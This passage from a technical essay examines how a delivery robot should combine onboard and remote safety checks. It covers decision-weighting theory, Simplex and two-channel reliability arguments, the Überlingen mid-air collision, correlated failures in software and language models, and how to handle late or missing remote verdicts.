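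A difference of two percentage points therefore determines which verdict prevails, and designers rarely know a check's accuracy that precisely. A later paper by Nitzan and Paroush, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, lists known accuracy, independent votes and symmetric alternatives among the result's assumptions. Alternatives are symmetric when both options are equally likely to be right and both kinds of error are equally serious. Under these assumptions, the more accurate of two checks always decides alone.

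Robots seldom face symmetric alternatives. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, extended the condition to unequal costs and unequal starting odds. For two checks it becomes

w₁ > w₂ + |ln(R × odds)|

where the odds are the number of unsafe proposals for each safe one. The weights of the 95% and 85% checks differ by 1.21. If half of all proposals are unsafe, the better check should decide alone only while R is between about 0.3 and 3.4. If 5% are unsafe, the range is about 5.7 to 64. The 1984 paper also covers the extreme case in which costs and starting odds outweigh every judge combined, and the best policy is to consult nobody. A robot with a cost ratio above 1,769 is in that position.

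The theorem assumes that each judge is equally accurate whichever option is right. The delivery robot's local check doesn't meet this assumption because it is more accurate on safe proposals than on unsafe ones. The bands above and the likelihood-ratio rule both account for this difference.

### Precedence earned by proof

Accuracy figures come from tests, and no test covers every street. Engineers sometimes give a component precedence because they can prove how it will behave, rather than because of its accuracy. Lui Sha described a well-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) says the system switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, to get the safety of the first and the features of the second. The University of Illinois slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, show a third part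 that checks safety and switches to the high-assurance controller when necessary.

Suppose, for example, that a fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a short checking program confirms that the items are in order and none is missing. If the result fails the check or arrives too late, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The final output is correct however bad the fast program is, and the slow program guarantees a minimum speed.

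A robot has to switch to its simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a delivery robot travelling at 5 mph (2.2 metres per second) reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs about 1.5 metres to stop. A simple rule could apply the brakes whenever the measured distance ahead falls to 1.5 metres plus a margin. Engineers could prove that this rule prevents collisions with stationary obstacles, provided that the sensors and brakes meet their specifications. The rule could then safely override the planner and the cloud model, even though both are far better at interpreting the street. The proof doesn't cover wet cement, so it doesn't justify overriding a "stop" issued because of cement.

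In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much safety a provable check can add. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was at most one failure per thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

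If each system failed once in a thousand demands, it would be tempting to multiply the two figures and claim one failure in a million. Littlewood and Rushby reject this calculation because some demands are harder than others. When one system fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other system is also more likely to fail. They replace the simple system's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If pA is the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and pB is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

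P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof has two cases. If the simple system is perfect, it handles every demand, so the pair can't fail. If it is imperfect, the proof assumes the worst case, in which it fails whenever the complex system does. The pair therefore fails only if the simple system is imperfect and the complex one fails on this demand. Whether the simple system is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so it provides no information about whether the complex system will fail on this one, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

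The argument sets a high standard for perfection. Proving that software matches its specification isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong. One failure in final testing ends the claim, and engineers must then replace the whole system, since a repair would not restore the claim. The argument also treats pA and pB as known numbers. Assessors have to estimate them, and a doubt about the shared safety requirements would raise both estimates at once. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a term C, the probability of a fault common to both systems:

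P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

If, for example, C is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 failures in 100,000 demands, and C contributes half of that.

In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo instead multiply the claimed bounds on pA and pB and add the doubts about each bound. If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

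The delivery robot's local check can't be the possibly perfect channel for every hazard, because it misses 20% of them. The braking rule inside it might qualify for the narrow task of not driving into a measured obstacle. A vision-language model is a poor candidate, because its first dangerous mistake in final testing would disqualify it.

Even a check that works perfectly can cause harm if its rule is a poor guide to the danger. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset one of the aircraft's data links. The monitor worked as designed, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

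### Dividing authority by subject

The error rates in the invented example are averages over two kinds of hazard. Some hazards depend on clearance and speed, such as a bollard in the robot's path, and others depend on what something is, such as wet cement. A local check may be excellent at judging the first kind and nearly useless at judging the second. The designer can therefore give each check authority over the kind of hazard it judges best.

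Suppose 400 of the 500 unsafe proposals involve clearance and 100 involve meaning. The local check misses 4 of the clearance hazards and 96 of the meaning hazards. The remote service misses 5% of each kind, or 20 clearance hazards and 5 meaning hazards. The totals are still 100 misses for the local check and 25 for the remote service. Suppose also that 200 of the local check's 475 false stops concern clearance, and that 100 of the remote service's 190 concern meaning.

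Under precedence by subject, the local check alone decides whether there is room, and the remote service alone decides whether the scene makes the movement inappropriate. The robot moves only if both answers are "clear".

| Rule | Missed hazards | False stops | Total cost at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service decides | 25 | 190 | 690 |
| Either can stop, on any subject | 5 | about 656 | about 756 |
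| Each decides its own subject | 9 | about 298 | about 478 |

With these invented figures, dividing authority by subject beats both other rules when a missed hazard is between about 7 and 89 times as bad as a false stop. Above 89, dividing authority does worse than unrestricted vetoes, because the 4 extra hazards it misses outweigh the false stops it avoids. Its advantage depends on how unevenly each check performs across subjects. If the local check made the same share of errors on both kinds of hazard, confining it to clearance would discard useful warnings.

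The rule also requires the remote service to send a reason with each verdict. The combiner uses the reason to distinguish an objection about a nearby obstacle, which the local check can measure better, from one about a police cordon, which the local check can't recognise. The remote service can send the wrong reason.

Some hazards fall within both checks' areas. A ball rolling out from behind a parked van is a small obstacle, but a child may be running after it. The remote service may recognise that risk, while the local check is better placed to detect the child when she appears. In such cases, letting either check stop the robot is safer than trying to assign the hazard to one of them.

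### Either may stop, neither may force motion

A designer can also let either check stop the robot, so that neither can override the other's stop. Sizewell B works this way, since either protection system can shut down the reactor on its own. The protective monitor in NavGPT-3 has a similar power to stop the robot but not to make it move.

This rule still lets a remote helper free a robot that has stopped needlessly. Suppose the local check mistakes a plastic bag for a solid obstacle. The helper can't cancel the stop, but can suggest backing up half a metre and passing on the left. The local check judges this suggestion as a new proposal, using current measurements because the helper's image may be out of date. If the local check rejects every route, the robot stays where it is until a person arrives. Robotaxi operators face the same choice when deciding what a remote assistant may order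 a car to do.

Littlewood and Rushby note that an arrangement in which either channel can intervene suits systems that have a safe state. A delivery robot is in a safe state when it stands at the kerb, but not when it halts halfway across a road, so a "stop" there should trigger a fallback such as continuing slowly to the far kerb. The local check is the natural choice to supervise the fallback, because the robot may have only seconds to get clear.

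### Do vetoes cause too many false stops?

Every new veto adds false stops. If any one of ten checks can halt the robot, and each stops 5% of safe proposals with independent errors, together they stop about 40% of safe proposals. The robot would make little progress, even though each check might look reasonable alone. Under Littlewood and Rushby's risk formula, false alarms also have more chances to occur than missed hazards have to do harm, because real hazards are rare but a check can raise a false alarm every time it runs.

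The designer can assess each veto by dividing the false stops it adds by the hazards that only it catches. The unrestricted local veto adds 465.5/20, or about 23 false stops per hazard, so it becomes worthwhile when missing a hazard is about 23 times as bad as a false stop. A narrower veto can add far fewer false stops per hazard. Suppose the remote service may stop the robot for any reason, but the local check may do so only over clearance. With the split between subjects above, the local veto still catches 19.8 of the 20 hazards but adds only 196 false stops, or about 10 per hazard. It then becomes worthwhile when missing a hazard is about 10 times as bad as a false stop.

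Making each false stop less disruptive also helps. Suppose the robot can respond to a doubtful verdict by slowing down, and a needless slowdown is half as bad as a needless stop. For hazards that slowing down prevents, the ratio of the harm from a missed hazard to the harm from a false alarm then doubles, so a veto that was too disruptive may be worth keeping. But the designer has to include the rare false alarm that comes at the worst possible moment, as happened on Flight 903.

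Silencing a simple alarm to avoid needless warnings has risks too. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two engines lost power. Their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and a simpler device monitored the levels and generated a low-fuel warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensor data and could estimate the levels more accurately.

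On this flight, the fuel computer that the system rated healthier couldn't get its commands to the pumps because of a fault. The system didn't count that computer as failed, so the simple device's warning stayed off. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that the simple device always be able to trigger the warning, so that either source could raise the alarm and the better-informed computers would no longer take precedence.

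### The Überlingen collision

The rule that either check can order a stop doesn't work for a machine that can't stop. An airliner on a collision course has to climb, descend or turn, and two checks can order opposite movements. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews followed different checks. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

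*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the final minute. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft through their transponders and every second recalculates the time to their closest approach. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The remote judge was an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was watching both aircraft on radar. Both were at 36,000 feet.

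| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend. |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. |
| 34 | The Boeing crew switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew, who acknowledge it. |
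| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. His reply was consistent with the aircraft's operations manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

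The controller had poor information. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on his radar display. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left. He also didn't know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing's crew to descend.

The collision might have been prevented if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. With TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, because he had not told it to leave that altitude. The Tupolev would then have passed about 1,100 feet below, judging by its altitude at the collision. Every machine in an encounter therefore has to follow the same precedence rule.

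The rules of the time did not ensure this. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the pilot Albright (2012) writes that US regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) regulations did not address the conflict. He also recalls that two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001. The investigators describe the ICAO rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted the required procedure differently because of this ambiguity.

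The BFU recommended in October 2002 that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS instructions, whatever a controller says before, during or after them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In May 2004 it asked for uniform rules and a direct ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. The case for giving the onboard system precedence is that its data are fresh and it coordinates both aircraft. The controller that night did not have fresh data and was not coordinating both aircraft.

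That precedence is narrow. At the altitude of the collision, TCAS issues instructions only when the closest approach is less than about 35 seconds away, and it can order only vertical movements. Controllers keep their authority over routes and altitudes the rest of the time. TCAS can also fail, since it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and each airliner carries only one unit. It takes precedence because, in the last half-minute, it is better than a controller at choosing the vertical movements that will avoid a collision.

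The Zurich controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after TCAS had contradicted it. He could have learned of the TCAS instruction only from a radio call, which he missed. BFU therefore also recommended that aircraft transmit TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. A delivery robot likewise needs to report a local stop automatically, so that a remote assistant knows about it before sending the next suggestion.

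## How much does a second check add when both can fail together?

So far, the argument for giving the local check a veto has been that it catches 20 hazards the remote service misses. This figure is based on the assumption that the two checks err independently, so the local check catches 80% of hazards whether or not the remote service detects them. But if one check misses a hazard, the other may be more likely than average to miss it too, and the veto would then prevent fewer misses.

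### The delivery robot with shared misses

Suppose the local check still misses 20% of the 500 unsafe proposals and the remote service still misses 5%, but both miss the same 4% instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. This could happen if a parked van hides the same children from both. Testing each check separately would not reveal the change. If either check can stop the robot, the pair now misses 20 unsafe proposals instead of 5. The remote service alone misses 25, so adding the local check prevents only 5 misses instead of 20.

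The veto still adds 465.5 false stops, or about 93 for each miss it prevents. A "stop" from the local check alone should therefore stop the robot only if a missed hazard is more than 93 times as bad as a false stop. With independent errors, that threshold was about 23 times.

| Share of unsafe proposals both checks miss | Missed hazards if either can stop | Misses the local veto prevents | Veto worthwhile if the cost ratio exceeds |
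|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5 | 20 | about 23 |
| 2% | 10 | 15 | about 31 |
| 3% | 15 | 10 | about 47 |
| 4% | 20 | 5 | about 93 |
| 5% | 25 | 0 | never worthwhile |

When the checks miss 4% of hazards together, the local check misses 80% of the hazards that the remote service misses, compared with 20% if their misses were independent. This share is a more useful measure than the correlation coefficient, which is misleading here. The correlation between their misses is only 0.34, which sounds weak, but it can't rise above 0.46 because the local check misses four times as many hazards as the remote service does.

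For the same reason, improving the local check doesn't always improve the pair. Suppose engineers retrain the local check and reduce its misses from 100 to 60, but the remote service was already catching all 40 of the hazards it newly detects. The pair still misses 20 hazards, the same number as before.

Shared errors on safe proposals have the opposite effect. If both checks stop for the same harmless plastic bag, the local veto causes no extra delay. If the local check also made all 190 of the remote service's false stops, its veto would add only 285 more, and the break-even ratio would fall from 93 to 57.

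### Correlated errors in graded scores

When a combiner averages two graded scores, errors that the checks share don't cancel. Bates and Granger studied this problem for pairs of forecasts in 1969. If σL and σR are the standard deviations of the local and remote scores' errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the weight on the local check that gives the smallest variance is

wL = (σR² − ρσLσR) / (σL² + σR² − 2ρσLσR)

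and the remote service gets the rest. In the cyclist example, the local score has a spread of 0.1 and the remote score a spread of 0.2.

| Correlation | Local weight | Remote weight | Spread of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.089 |

The noisier check, here the remote service, should get zero weight when the correlation between the two checks' errors reaches the smaller error spread divided by the larger, which is 0.5 in this case. Above 0.5, the formula gives the remote score a negative weight, because its error is then mostly a larger copy of the local check's error, and subtracting part of it brings the average closer to the truth. A robot designer should still set the weight to zero, because a negative weight would make the robot less likely to stop when the remote service raises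 a stronger alarm.

Forecasting errors are usually correlated. *Combining forecasts*, a Wharton School review with the same title as Clemen's, finds that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so.

The designer also has to estimate the weights from data, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show how much that can cost. If the estimated weight varies independently of the scores, it adds this amount to the variance of the average:

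(variance of the weight) × (variance of the difference between the scores)

At a correlation of 0.25, the best weighted average of the two scores has a variance of 0.0094, compared with 0.0100 for the local score alone. The difference between the scores has a variance of 0.04. If the designer's estimate of the weight has a standard deviation of more than 0.125, errors in the weight add more variance than averaging removes, and the robot would do better to use the local score alone.

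### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the independence assumption directly in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The method depends on different programmers making different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same carefully corrected specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

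The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. Based on the test statistic Knight and Leveson report, independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

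The pairs behind these averages differed widely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures in the million inputs would have been 0.3. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, so a system that needed only one of the two to be right would have failed exactly as often as version 8 alone. Versions 6 and 22 also came from different universities, but they failed together only 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

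Many of the shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for any of these shared faults.

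Knight and Leveson are careful not to overextend their result. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and there was only one task. The experiment also counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input without giving the same wrong launch decision. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that multiplying two failure rates can greatly overstate the benefit of a second program, but it doesn't show that a second program is useless.

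Experiments also can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, as Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### Why separate checks fail on the same cases

Littlewood and Rushby's point that some demands are harder than others applies to separately written programs too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already turned it into a formula. Let θ be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on a given input. For two programs picked at random,

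P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both checks fail if their failures are independent. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. They illustrate the effect with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

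The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few hard inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. On average, a program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000, but the formula that accounts for varying difficulty gives a factor of about 100. With the same figures, a pair that fails only when both programs fail would do so about 6 times per million runs, compared with 0.04 times if failures were independent.

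The delivery robot's hazards also vary in difficulty. In the earlier split by subject, the local check missed 4 of 400 clearance hazards and 96 of 100 hazards that depend on meaning. The remote service missed the same share of each kind, 5%, so the expected number of joint misses was still 5, as it would be if the checks were independent.

Suppose instead that the remote service also finds meaning harder, and misses 5 clearance hazards and 20 meaning hazards. Its total is still 25. Even if the checks err independently within each kind, the expected number of joint misses is

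5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.96 = 19.25

This is almost the 20 in the example of shared misses, even without a dirty lens or common software fault. If the remote service instead missed 24 clearance hazards and only 1 meaning hazard, the expected number would be 1.2, which is lower than for independent checks. Eckhardt and Lee's formula can't give a result better than independence, because it draws both programs from the same population and a variance can't be negative. Checks with different weaknesses can do better than independent ones, so a designer choosing a remote service should look first at its record on the hazards that the local check misses.

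### The beta factor

Engineers who design industrial safety systems usually allow for shared failures with one number. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the beta factor, β, the fraction of one channel's failures that affect all the channels. If each of two channels fails to act with probability p when needed, and either can shut the plant down, then approximately

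P(both fail) = [(1 − β)p]² + βp

If each check fails on 1 in 1,000 demands (p) and 10% of those failures affect both checks (β), the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, almost always from a shared cause. If the checks failed independently, the pair would fail about once in a million demands. Adding the second check therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000.

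A draft of the standard (IEC, 1997) gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors. Engineers choose a value by scoring the design against a checklist. According to the draft, its tables rest on engineering judgement because no data were available to calibrate them. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), training slides from the 61508 Association, uses 10% for pressure transmitters in a worked example.

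Field data suggest that such values can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It recommends values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. For fire dampers, 23 of the 44 dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not detected were part of common-cause events. The review counted similar components that failed together anywhere on an installation, including ones that didn't back each other up. Rates varied greatly between installations, so the averages are a rough guide to any one plant.

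A robot designer can't simply use one of these values, because they describe faults in industrial hardware. A robot's checks can both approve a dangerous movement even when every component is working. A single β is also better suited to channels that are about equally reliable. In the example of shared misses, the channels differ in reliability, so the 20 joint misses are 80% of the remote service's misses but only 20% of the local check's.

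### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Language models have revived interest in writing multiple versions of the same program by making programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A robot's onboard and remote checks may both use language models, so designers also face the question of how much a second model adds when both can fail together.

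*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A vision-language model and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

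Choosing a second model from a different company may help only a little. After allowing for accuracy and some other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the onboard model is strong, replacing a weak remote model with a strong one may therefore reduce the remote model's total misses but increase the share that the onboard model also misses.

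These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For an unsafe proposal, "clear" is the only wrong verdict, so two checks that both miss it always agree. The designer needs to know how often both are wrong, which these percentages don't measure.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to this. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it calculates the share where both give the same wrong answer. Across four pairs of models on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. The equivalent figure for the delivery robot is 5/120, or 0.04, with independent misses and 20/105, or 0.19, with shared ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the result also depends on how often each model errs, but the wide range is a good reason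 to measure the actual pair before relying on it.

Adding more models and taking a vote may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the questions the vote got wrong had been answered correctly by at least one model. Unlike an exam candidate, who has to choose an answer, a robot can stop whenever any check objects, though this causes more false stops.

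These experiments make independence a poor default assumption, but none of them measured safety verdicts on a moving robot. They don't provide the 4% figure or any other rate for a real pair of checks.

### What a robot's two checks share

The most obvious shared source of failure is the camera image, which can be affected by mud, glare and blind spots. A larger model can interpret the image better, but it can't see a child behind a van. A laser scanner or a second camera on the robot would help with the mud. The 1997 draft gives 7.5 points towards a lower β for sensors that work on different physical principles. It gives only 2 points for separate designers who don't communicate, and only for logic units. The points are judgements, but they fit Knight and Leveson's finding that separation alone doesn't prevent shared mistakes.

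A different kind of sensor can back up the first only on hazards that both can detect. A laser scanner measures wet cement as flat ground, so it can't back up a camera-based check for that hazard.

Shared training data can produce the same blind spot in models that run on separate computers. If neither model has seen many pictures of people lying on a pavement, both may label one as a pile of clothes. The risk is greater if engineers train the small onboard model to reproduce the large remote model's answers, because it will also learn some of the large model's mistakes. They could instead train the onboard model on hazards that the remote model has missed. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers similarly look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make two designs differ.

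The local system's question can also mislead the remote service. Suppose the onboard software wrongly labels a fallen cyclist's dark jacket as a bin bag and sends the question, "May I drive around this bag?" A remote assistant who sees a small, cropped picture may check only whether there is room. The answer then depends on the error that the second check was supposed to catch. The robot could instead send the whole scene and first request a description of what is in it, without including its own label, but that would take more time and bandwidth.

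Finally, both verdicts pass through the combiner. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* points out that a single voting component can defeat the redundancy of two channels, because its failure disables both, and suggests using two switches, either of which can cut the power. On a robot, the local check and the receiver for remote commands could each control one of these switches, as long as cutting the power leaves the robot safe.

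### Cameras outside the robot

A remote service with its own view of the scene can catch hazards that onboard sensors cannot. NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is a design for factories and warehouses in which cameras around the building watch the robots and workers, and software detects possible safety events and alerts the systems that respond to them. NVIDIA says this gives robots information about areas that walls, loads and vehicles hide from their own sensors, which reduces slowdowns. Its introduction to the design gives no test results or error rates.

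Outside cameras help most when blocked views cause most of the shared misses. Suppose 12 of the delivery robot's 20 shared misses involve hidden people, and outside cameras let the remote service detect all 12. The remote service's misses then fall from 25 to 13, and the misses shared by both checks fall from 20 to 8. The local veto still prevents only 5 misses, so its break-even ratio stays at about 93.

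Suppose instead that those 12 misses come from a dirty camera, and a new onboard sensor lets the local check catch them. The pair again misses 8, but the local veto now prevents 17 misses instead of 5. If the sensor causes no new false stops, the break-even ratio falls to about 27. The robot also keeps this protection when it loses its connection and can't receive warnings from the outside cameras.

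Cameras outside the robot can still fail at the same time as its onboard check. Smoke or a power cut can affect the whole building, and the cameras' software may have the same gaps in its training data as the robot's. The cameras also have to be installed, which is practical in a warehouse but much harder along every sidewalk on a delivery route.

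## What should the robot do when the remote verdict is late or missing?

The rules for combining the onboard and remote verdicts require both before the robot moves, but some remote verdicts will arrive after the robot has had to act, or not at all.

### Transmission delay and time to an answer

Transmission delay is the time a message takes to travel one way between the robot and the remote service. The time to an answer, measured from the robot's request to the verdict's arrival, is longer because it includes both journeys, any wait for a free assistant or server, and the time spent judging the scene. A car travelling at 35 mph covers 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds, a typical transmission delay, and 47 metres in 3 seconds, a plausible time for a person to answer.

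In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving cars or trucks how quickly their vehicles and remote assistants can communicate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, lists the companies' one-way delays. The last column shows how far a vehicle travels during each delay at 35 mph.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms (median) | 2.3 m |
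| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms (median) | 3.9 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | 1.6–2.2 m, worst case 7.8 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 ms | 4.7 m |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.3 m |
| Zoox | worst case 333 ms | 5.2 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | no figure given | |

Markey's office considers these differences a safety concern because each company has in effect set its own limit. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that sets a safe delay for remote assistance. The 300-millisecond figure doesn't directly apply to remote assistance, which doesn't involve continuous steering.

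Transmission takes up only a small part of the wait for a remote answer. Waymo's reply to Markey puts the average wait at "a matter of seconds". If that means 3 seconds, sending data there and back at 150 milliseconds each way accounts for a tenth of it. Using an assistant abroad would add 0.2 seconds. Reducing the time a person needs to understand the scene would usually save more than a faster network. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives no delay figure for Aurora's driverless trucks, but explains that an unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

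Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. Many late answers are therefore harmless because the car no longer needs them. The claim is hard to check because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

### Giving each verdict an expiry time

A late verdict can be worse than none if the robot treats it as current. For example, the remote service's score of 0.1 in the driveway case was based on the scene before the child appeared.

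The combiner can guard against this by checking the age of the evidence behind each verdict. The robot stamps every request with the image's capture time and an identifier for the proposal, and the remote service returns both with its verdict. The robot can then measure the age on its own clock, without synchronising it with the data centre's. The identifier prevents a "clear" for one driveway from releasing the robot at the next.

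How long a "clear" remains valid depends on how quickly the scene could become dangerous. Suppose the robot proposes to roll two metres forward, which takes about 0.9 seconds, and the image shows nobody within 6 metres of its path. A child running at 3 metres per second could reach the path in 2 seconds. The robot has to finish its movement before then, so the latest safe starting time after the image is

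L = d/v − m = 6/3 − 0.9 = 1.1 seconds

where d is the distance to the nearest place where a person could be hidden, v is the person's speed and m is the duration of the movement. An answer that takes 3 seconds is useless for this purpose, however accurate it is. But an answer about whether the cement ahead is wet may hold for half an hour. If the local check watches for people entering the path, the remote verdict needs to stay valid only for the hazards that the local check can't recognise, and its expiry time can be much longer.

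An expired "stop", however, should stay in force until the robot gets a newer verdict. If the remote service detected a police cordon ten seconds ago, the cordon may still be there. The robot should send a new request so that it doesn't wait forever.

May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles in several US cities, told Senator Markey that its system prevents vehicles from executing expired commands, but it didn't say how soon a command expires. Zoox and Waymo instead rely on the onboard system to reject advice that no longer fits road conditions. That system also has to handle advice that was wrong from the start.

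### Why a missing verdict is not a "clear"

Software can accidentally treat a missing verdict as approval. In a weighted average, "clear" counts as 0, and programmers often use 0 as the starting value for a number that hasn't arrived yet. With this default, if the local check has a weight of 0.3, the remote service has a weight of 0.7 and the threshold for stopping is 0.5, the score can't exceed 0.3 when the connection is lost. The robot then won't stop even if the local check detects a child directly ahead.

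A more careful programmer might divide the score by the total weight of the checks that returned a result. The local check's weight then rises from 0.3 to 1, so it alone determines the decision. This is much safer than the first version, but it changes the combining rule without reporting the change.

We can use the delivery robot's figures to see how much that change matters. Suppose either check can stop the robot, their errors are independent, and 10% of remote verdicts go missing at random.

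| Treatment of missing verdicts | Missed hazards | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| None missing | 5 | about 656 |
| Missing counts as "clear" | 14.5 | about 638 |
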